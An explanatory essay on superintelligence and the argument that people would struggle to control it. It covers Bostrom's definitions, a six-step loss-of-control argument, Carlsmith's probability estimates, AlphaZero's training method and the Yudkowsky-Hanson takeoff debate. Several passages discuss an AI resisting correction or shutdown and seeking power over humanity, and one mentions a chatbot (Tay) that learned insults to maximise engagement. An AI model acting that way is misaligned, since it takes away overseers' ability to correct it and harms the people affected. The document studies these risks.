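# Superintelligence and the argument that it would be hard to control

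## What superintelligence means and how the argument runs

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all fields of interest. Writers use the word mostly for AI systems that might exist in the future. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that people would find it very hard to control such a system, that is, to remain able to correct it, redirect it or shut it down. One version of their argument starts with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human players at three board games, and extends the reasoning to the activities that human power depends on.

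The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's warning that even if people kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should feel greatly humbled. Irving John Good, who had been the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described how machines might come to surpass people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that would far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine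 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Popular quotations often drop that proviso, which appears in an extract on Bookmate, an e-book service. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. Good also forecast, in a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which turned out wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the subject its present vocabulary. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for superhuman AI arriving within the first third of the twenty-first century, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined the dangers at length.

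Bostrom's definition changed little between 1998 and 2014. In 1998 he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces Bostrom's 2014 wording, an intellect whose cognitive performance far outstrips that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Both versions require breadth, which excludes a chess program however well it plays, but not consciousness or any particular hardware. In 1998 Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and they do worse than one human brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. The 2014 book allows three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence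 thinks faster than people, a quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as people and vastly better, and a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform every existing cognitive system. An organisation could in principle qualify as a collective superintelligence, but it would have to outperform all of today's firms.

### Skill, learning and power

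People discussing superintelligence often conflate skill at a task, speed of learning, and power in the world, but a system can have a lot of one and little of the others.

Skill is easiest to measure in games. Chess players use the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

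expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and with a gap of 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. A draw counts as half a win, so an expected score can differ from the chance of winning. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The scale has no upper limit, so it can describe play beyond the human range. But a rating applies only to one game and one pool of opponents, and it doesn't show how long the player took to reach that level.

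That last matter is speed of learning, so Sotala asks two separate questions: how much more capable than people AI systems can become, and how easily, in time and resources, they could acquire superhuman capability. Sotala uses the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter formalize this in terms of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. At each step, the program chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. In chess, the action is a move, the observation is the new position, and the reward can be zero until the game ends, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Over many games, training adjusts the program to favour the kinds of move that tended to precede wins. If the program plays against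 itself, which is called self-play, it always has an opponent of its own strength.

Little in this procedure is specific to chess except the rules and the score, so a reinforcement-learning method may be a general learner, one that masters many different tasks without being redesigned for each. It does need a score, and training goes most smoothly with a checkable reward, one that a program can compute automatically, such as a won game, a passed test or a verified proof. Human experts depend on feedback too. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which chess masters, weather forecasters and test pilots perform well, while parole officers, stock brokers and clinical psychologists do not. A weather forecaster faces the same task repeatedly and soon finds out whether each prediction was right.

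Power, the capacity to bring things about in the world, does not follow directly from either skill or learning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes seriously the idea that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, but points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to them. A lone human without education or tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. According to a summary of their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they trace human power to the use of tools and regard superintelligence as an incoherent concept once capability is distinguished from power. I think the wording of Bostrom's definition avoids the charge of incoherence, because it mentions only cognitive performance. But anyone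 who fears a superintelligence must then argue separately that cognitive performance would bring power.

### The six steps

The argument can then take the following form.

1. Human skill is far from the limit, and a general learner can pass it quickly.
2. The same can happen across the tasks on which livelihood and power depend, such as research, engineering, persuasion, business and war.
3. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence may be faster than people can adapt.
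4. Such systems will act as agents with goals: they will choose actions in order to bring about some outcome.
5. Those goals may differ from ours, and a capable agent would then resist correction.
6. In a conflict, the more capable side prevails.

If all six hold, people who build such systems stand to lose control of them, and could not expect to win it back.

The transition in step 3 is called takeoff. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016 based loosely on Bostrom's book, distinguishes a slow takeoff over decades or centuries from a fast one over days or weeks. In a moderate takeoff, AI might go from below a smart adult to far above Einstein in about a year. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described could make takeoff fast, but step 3 depends only on how the speed of takeoff compares with that of laws, institutions and safety research.

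Steps 1 to 3 are empirical, so measurements of programs can support or undermine them, as can forecasts once their dates arrive. Step 4 is also mainly empirical because it depends on whether developers build systems that pursue outcomes, though people first have to agree on what counts as an agent. Step 5 makes two claims. The first is empirical and concerns what researchers call alignment, the match between a trained system's goals and what the people responsible for it intend. The second, that a capable agent with other goals would resist correction, is largely conceptual. Staying switched on helps with almost any aim, and theorists can use a formal model to work out when an agent would act to stay on. Their results apply to real systems only to the extent that the model's assumptions do.

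Step 6 depends on what "more capable" means. If it means "better able to win conflicts", the step is true by definition and therefore uninformative. If it means "better at research, planning, persuasion and so on", the step is an empirical claim about how far skill makes up for fewer resources and a weaker starting position. The argument needs the empirical claim, because steps 1 and 2 establish only superior skill.

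*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public statements about AI risk into premises, labels some of those premises evaluative. For example, when it reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's case against fears about AI, it labels the premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim as factual, and the premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof as evaluative. None of the six steps above is evaluative. They conclude that humans would lose control, not that this would be bad, so a person who welcomed rule by machines could accept all of them. Carlsmith's argument also has six premises, though he divides it differently, and his last premise adds a value judgment. It states that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, which means roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

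### How the probabilities combine

A chain of steps is only as probable as all the steps taken together. The probability that all six are true is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Suppose someone thinks each of the six steps is 80% likely and treats them as independent, so that learning that one is true leaves the others at 80%. The probability that all six are true is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. Although this person finds every step likely, they should put the odds against the argument as a whole at nearly three to one.

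Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070 by assigning a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones were true. The first premise, at 65%, was that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand what power over people would gain them, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power. Carlsmith gave 80% to there being strong incentives to build such systems, and 40% to the premise that systems which would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would. The last three premises were that some systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage (65%), that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone (40%), and that such disempowerment is a catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable from the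 start and asked readers to hold them lightly, and by May 2022 had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

One objection to this calculation is that the steps are not independent. If AI systems came to surpass people at research in general, they would presumably surpass them at AI research, which would make a fast takeoff more likely. If each of the six steps is still 80% likely when considered alone, but every step after the first is 95% likely once the earlier ones are granted, the joint probability is 0.8 × 0.95^5, or about 0.62. Six steps that are each 80% likely alone can have any joint probability from zero to 80%, depending on how they are related.

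People seem to be bad at making this correction in their heads. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, uses the example of a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at 2% overall. When Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. A candidate who passes four unlikely stages is evidently stronger than the forecaster supposed, and Yudkowsky thinks people update too little when they only imagine such a success. He adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

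One nomination race cannot discredit the method, and the multiplication rule is a theorem. A reader replying to Yudkowsky recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time. Carlsmith, who discusses the same biases, notes that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how much it assumes. As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises and still got about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%. The product is 77%, which Soares still thought was a bit low. Since the premises were the same, a gap that wide can only come from different beliefs about AI.

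The number of steps can also be a reason for optimism. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the objection that a dangerous superintelligence would have to get past several checkpoints where people could intervene, including the decision to build it, the handover of resources, access to weapons and the chance to shut it down. The objection shows that people will have opportunities to intervene, but not that they will take them, and the last checkpoint is available only if step 5 is false or the system is too weak to resist effectively. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the case to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify the "survival stories" in which humanity lasts into the far future. A commentary, *AI survival stories, types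 of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), notes that this reverses the usual starting point, since the decision-maker assumes destruction and asks what would prevent it. The reversal does not change the probability of destruction, which equals the probability that every survival story fails.

AI could be dangerous even if some of the six steps don't hold. A slow takeoff, which would make step 3 false, could still end in a loss of control if nobody solved the alignment problem in time, and Carlsmith's argument does not require an especially rapid rise in capabilities. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the premises as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a route without open conflict, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A product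 of six probabilities would leave this scenario out if the last step is victory in a conflict.

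## AlphaZero: one program that passed human play in three games

The best-known evidence for step 1, that human skill is far from the limit and a general learner can pass it quickly, comes from board games. In December 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented AlphaZero. The program became stronger than any person at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without studying any human games.

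IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later chess programs were stronger still. But people had put a lot of chess knowledge into these programs. Stockfish, which won the leading computer championship in 2016, rated positions by features its programmers had picked, such as pawn structure and king safety, and searched tens of millions of positions per second for the line with the best rating. Go programs, meanwhile, stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, 4–1. It had learned first from expert games and then from games against itself. In October 2017 *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. AlphaZero is AlphaGo Zero without the parts that suited only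 Go.

### How AlphaZero learns

The program combines a neural network with a search. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. It takes a board position, s, and produces two outputs. One is a list p of probabilities, one for each legal move. The other is a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result for the player to move, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The parameters start random, so at first both outputs are worthless.

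Before every move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a path of possible moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds the resulting v to a running average for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each point on the path, the program takes the move with the highest value of

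Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, the total covers all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows.

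After the simulations, each move's search probability is its share of the visits, and π is the list of these probabilities. The program picks its move at random in proportion to π, which keeps the training games varied, and then does the same for the other side. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z, which is 1, 0 or −1. The program stores every position of the game with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move.

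Training then adjusts θ so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define as

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is the negative sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the natural logarithm of the network's probability. It is smallest when p equals π. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages parameters far from zero, which tend to make the network fit the stored games too closely and new ones badly.

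Take an invented position with three legal moves, A, B and C. The network outputs p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = 0.1, so it favours A and sees a slight advantage. Suppose that after 100 simulations A has 60 visits and an average value of 0.05, B has 30 visits and 0.20, and C has 10 visits and −0.10. With k set to 1, the scores are

- A: 0.05 + 0.5 × 10/61 = 0.13
- B: 0.20 + 0.3 × 10/31 = 0.30
- C: −0.10 + 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.08

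The next simulation therefore tries B. If the averages stay about the same, most of the remaining simulations will too, and the final counts might be 88, 696 and 16, which makes π = (0.11, 0.87, 0.02). If the player to move goes on to win, z = 1 and the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is 0.11 × 0.69 + 0.87 × 1.20 + 0.02 × 1.61, or about 1.16. Leaving aside the last term, which doesn't depend on the position, the loss is 1.97. If repeated updates move p to (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) and v to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.32. The network then gives B the highest probability before any search, so the next search from a similar position starts from better guesses.

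If the player had lost, z would be −1 and training would pull v down, but it would still pull p towards B. The search supplies a better target for every move, whoever wins. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, the host Dwarkesh Patel points out that the program therefore doesn't have to work out which of its moves decided the game. The search also makes the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 Elo without search, and the complete program at 5,185.

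### The results

DeepMind trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps in each game, with 4,096 positions per step. In the 2017 runs, 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, generated the training games, and 64 newer TPUs updated the network. AlphaZero then played Stockfish in chess and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. In Go, it played AlphaGo Zero, though DeepMind measured its progress during training against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *Science*) reported a fuller evaluation, with new matches and some different training times.

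| Game | Time to pass the benchmark, 2017 | Time to pass it, 2018 | 100-game match, 2017 | Match, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | under 2 hours | 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won |
| Go | 8 hours | 30 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% of games won |

AlphaZero won the first chess match while searching 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Its network let it concentrate on a few promising lines. That is closer to how people play, but people search far fewer positions. A human grandmaster considers hundreds per decision and AlphaZero tens of thousands, according to *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's account for general readers (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

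Chess programmers and players objected to the conditions of that match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, complained that the version of Stockfish used was a year old, that it had far too little memory for the number of search threads it was running, and that a fixed minute per move made its time management useless. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura thought the hardware was unequal. Others pointed out that Stockfish normally plays with a library of prepared openings.

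The 2018 match addressed most of these criticisms. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. AlphaZero also won further matches against a newer Stockfish and against a variant with a strong opening library. But the critics were partly right, because AlphaZero's lead, by the Elo formula, fell from about 100 points in the 2017 match to about 52 in the 2018 match. The hardware was still hard to compare, since AlphaZero had four TPUs in addition to its 44 cores, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

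The dispute matters less for step 1 than it did to chess programmers. AlphaZero's evaluation involved no human opponents, and both chess programs were already far better than people. AlphaZero's contribution in chess was how it reached that level. Go provides better evidence of how far skill can extend beyond the human level. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol in four games out of five, so it gives a rough human reference point. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player should score about one point in 4,000 games. The ratings come from fast games among programs, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but a version trained for only three days had already beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0 at tournament speed.

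Silver and colleagues also tested whether human examples help. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong players. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network and played better at first, but within 24 hours the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations that experts had not found in centuries of play.

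### What "4 hours" leaves out

Newspapers emphasized that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in four hours, and that speed became part of the debate about takeoff between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The elapsed time is correct, but it is a poor measure of how much experience the program needed.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. If the games came at an even rate across the training steps, it had played about 19 million of them when it passed Stockfish. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero therefore learned in much less time than people do, but it needed far more games. That matters little when practice is easy to run and computers can do it in parallel, but it would be a serious limit on a task where each attempt takes a week.

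Running 5,000 TPU processors for four hours is equivalent to running one for over two years. Training for Go took far longer than four hours. *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* (Yamashita, 2019), a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, points out that the published training time for Go rose from 34 hours to 13 days and the number of games from 21 million to 140 million, and asks whether this was a typing error. DeepMind's account for general readers also gives 13 days. By the later figures, AlphaZero needed 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, so the popular summary that it surpassed people at all three games within a day is slightly wrong for Go.

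Outsiders needed a great deal of computing to reproduce the results. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation from Facebook, reports that a single training run took millions of games and days on thousands of TPUs. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a strong Go program once took a whole DeepMind team and millions of dollars, but now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. One reason is KataGo, an open-source program from 2020 whose developer cut the computing needed for training about fortyfold.

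The four hours also leave out the years people spent designing the method. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, Plaat (2020) calls AlphaGo the culmination of decades of research. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search described above, dates from 2006. Most specialists thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate for games until 2013, when one learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DeepMind combined tree search with neural networks about two years later. AlphaZero also reused settings that the team had tuned for AlphaGo Zero. Four hours is therefore a fair estimate only of how long the method would take to learn another similar game.

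### How general the method was

AlphaZero meets the definition of a general learner within a certain class of games. DeepMind used the same algorithm, the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. The only settings that differed were the amount of random exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves, and, in the 2018 version, the schedule for the size of the updates. Chess and shogi also tested how general the method was, because it was developed for Go, whose rules are the same everywhere on the board and don't change when the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaGo Zero had used that symmetry to get eight training positions from each one. AlphaZero did not, and still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero in 2018.

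Each trained AlphaZero network could play only one game. DeepMind started each one from random parameters, so nothing learned in chess carried over to shogi. People had to supply the complete rules, a grid-shaped description of the board and a numbering of the possible moves (4,672 in chess). Silver and colleagues thought the method might master any game in which nothing is hidden from the players, but acknowledged that AI systems often fail when their task changes even slightly. AlphaZero's method avoids this problem by training again, which works if there is time and a way to practise the new task.

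DeepMind's next program, MuZero, did not need the rules for its planning. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, observe that planning programs had relied on known rules or an accurate simulator, which kept them out of robotics and industrial control. MuZero learns three functions that substitute for the rules. The first turns what the program observes into an internal state, a list of numbers. The second takes that state and a possible action, and outputs the next state and the immediate reward. The third takes a state and outputs p and v, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on these internal states. Training adjusts all three functions together so that, over five imagined steps, the predicted rewards, move probabilities and results match what the search and the game produced. The internal state does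 not have to resemble a board, because it is used only to make these predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Using the same method on 57 Atari games, it achieved a median score about twenty times that of human testers and beat the previous best program on 42 games. In Go, its learned model was as good for planning as the real rules, even when the search ran about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search helped less and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate in Atari.

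MuZero still learned by playing, and software that knew the rules ran the games and kept the score. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version that needed less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median of seven times the human score. The 2019 program was built for games in which an action always has the same effect, and it did not address games with hidden cards, such as poker.

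### Which features of the games mattered

In February 2018, before MuZero, Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* reported several AI researchers' doubts. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," said Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington. The researchers' reasons and AlphaZero's design suggest what made board games so easy to learn.

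| Feature | What it gave AlphaZero | A task that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules that a computer can run | Error-free look-ahead | Screwing on a bottle cap with a robot hand |
| Nothing hidden | A position that contains all the facts | A business negotiation |
| Two opposed sides | An opponent of equal strength at every stage | Diagnosing an illness |
| A result that the rules decide | A correct z for every game | Driving safely, legally and promptly |
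| Fast and harmless failure | Tens of millions of practice games | Surgery |

Some of these features turned out to be unnecessary. A program had already won at a game with hidden information by then. In January 2017 Libratus, written by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professional poker players over 20 days. Quanta Magazine described the war game StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, as one that AI still couldn't win, but two years later Plaat counted it among the breakthroughs of self-play. Many of the Atari games MuZero played have no second player. On the need for exact rules, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the magazine that there is a huge difference between a perfect model of the environment and a learned one, especially when reality is complex. MuZero's results show no such difference in Go and perhaps some in Atari, which is roughly what one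 would expect from Bengio's remark.

The last two rows have held up better. All of these programs had a score that a computer could calculate and a setting where they could fail millions of times with little harm. The same was true of MuZero's first practical job, in 2022, when DeepMind used a version of it to compress YouTube videos and saved about 4% of the data on average. A computer can compress the same clip repeatedly and measure each result. But a score that is easy to calculate can still reward the wrong behavior. Domingos's example was Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people. It ended up posting racist insults because they got a reaction.

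François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised a different doubt in the same article: "Humans are not very good at games." If so, a large margin over people at Go may overstate how far machines could surpass them in activities that suit the human brain better, perhaps conversation or handling objects. This argument applies less clearly to research and engineering, which people also took up recently in evolutionary terms.

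The games therefore establish the first half of step 1 for the tasks where anyone has measured it. The best human play at Go was far below what is possible, and nobody has shown that AlphaGo Zero's play was near the limit. The games support the second half for tasks that have a checkable reward and allow a program to practise easily on a huge scale. Under those two conditions, a general learner passed human skill in hours or days, with little redesign from one game to the next. How far this result applies to the tasks in step 2 depends on how many of them can meet the same conditions, which researchers have since tested by training language models by trial and error.

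## The 2017 dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began a long argument, on a blog they then shared, about whether one project's AI could outgrow the rest of the world within a short time. Yudkowsky thought this was likely and called it "foom". Hanson expected ability to come from many parts built by many firms, so that the gains would spread and the whole economy would speed up without any single project leaving it behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a live debate in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. They resumed the argument in October 2017 over AlphaGo Zero.

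Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AI growth would be local, meaning confined to one AI or one team, more than about its speed. Hanson, extrapolating from the farming and industrial revolutions, allowed for an economy that doubles every month, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. He read Yudkowsky as predicting that an AI would grow within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky allowed some years for bringing an AI to the critical point, and thought the argument would still hold if the takeoff itself took two years.

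### Design or accumulated knowledge

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the step from chimpanzees to humans. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in humans. Yet people do science and chimpanzees don't, even when people raise them. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in brain architecture had made a huge range of activities possible at once, and that a team of programmers might find a similar change. In 2011 he guessed that about ten major insights were still missing. Faster hardware would add to the effect, since neurons run at about 200 cycles a second and a laptop at two billion. A machine that did the brain's work a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

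Hanson credited culture, because language let people pass on what they learned and so accumulate knowledge over the generations. Chimpanzees had too little culture for this to begin, and they could neither copy humans nor complement them. On this view, a mind's power comes mostly from its content, a vast stock of facts, routines and strategies. Hanson compared a mind to New York. Somebody could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's strength lies in the thousands of things already in it. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine whose design lets it do a job.

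The chimpanzee comparison doesn't settle the dispute. Even on Hanson's account, something about early humans had to change before culture could accumulate, which helps Yudkowsky's case. But as Hanson pointed out, the change did not let the first humans support a larger population right away. It only made that ability grow faster, and the benefit took many thousands of years to appear.

Hanson also cited Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out to improve its own tools. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop from better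 tools to better toolmaking had been too weak, because Engelbart's tools didn't change their users' brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking.

### Whether one project could pull far ahead

For a local takeoff, one team's AI would have to find new insights faster than all the other teams combined, even while those teams shared theirs. Hanson thought this unlikely because ideas leak. Companies settle in Silicon Valley knowing that departing employees will take secrets with them, but they also benefit from other companies' leaks. If a team and its rivals each have thirty ideas the other lacks, the team's overall lead is small. Yudkowsky answered that the U.S. National Security Agency does keep its secrets, and that one species, humans, had already beaten all the others.

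Hanson granted one exception. A computer copy of a scanned human brain would be useless until it was almost exactly right, and the first team to get one working could run many copies if computing was cheap by then.

A lead in time gives a project a larger advantage when all projects are improving faster. Suppose ability doubles every T months at every project, and one project is m months ahead of the next. Its ability is then 2^(m/T) times that of the next project. A six-month lead gives a factor of 1.4 if ability doubles every year, and 64 if it doubles every month. When Hanson and Yudkowsky took questions at Jane Street, Hanson agreed that a faster takeoff is more likely to be local, other speeds being equal. Leaks make a local takeoff less likely because they shorten the lead.

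### How each read the program

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. It had a simple design and came from a single laboratory, whereas Hanson's theory called for components from a market of specialised companies. Within about two years, computer Go had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond human play, without any AI needing to improve itself. Yudkowsky recalled having said that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought Go had confirmed it. He had also lost money betting against AlphaGo's progress, and took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own was.

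Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had several such tools, he said, including sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks in many fields, but they had not added up to anything close to human-level AI. Programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and the hard part is managing the complexity. Hanson was concerned with how fast one system's abilities could grow relative to the rest of the world, across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. He thought progress averaged over all those tasks had been slow, and he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

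Both men also described the evidence they would look for. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He said Hanson might now rely on the assumption that the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, that people gathered them over centuries, and that AI systems cannot absorb them quickly. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because the world ends if it is false, and wanted people to watch for signs against it. Hanson would look at how complex the strongest broad systems are, starting with the human brain and later including AI systems of similar breadth. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said that long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would favour Yudkowsky, but that AlphaGo Zero was a single data point.

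Given what was known in October 2017, Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was narrow. It played only Go, and self-play could replace human knowledge of the game only because everything about good play follows from the rules. But his comparison with sorting understated what the program could do. A sorting algorithm doesn't learn, and AlphaGo Zero's method was soon applied successfully to chess and shogi.

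### Christiano's slow takeoff

The next leading defender of gradual progress was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, whose 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revived some of Hanson's arguments and added others. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the later debate, quotes Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, since otherwise every takeoff would qualify. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year and doubling in one year requires 100%, compared with roughly 3% in recent times.

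Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first. If an AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would have nearly as much effect on the world, AI will transform the economy before anyone builds one. He accepted that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception in the history of technology.

The chimpanzees look like another exception. Christiano, quoted in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, answers that natural selection was not mainly favouring chimpanzees that were good at science or at building up a culture, so a simple change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. But AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so he expects it to improve more smoothly.

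Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a precursor with 95% of the technology may not have even 10% of the effect. For example, the first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI systems from changing the economy much, so that growth would stay near 5% a year until the world abruptly ended.

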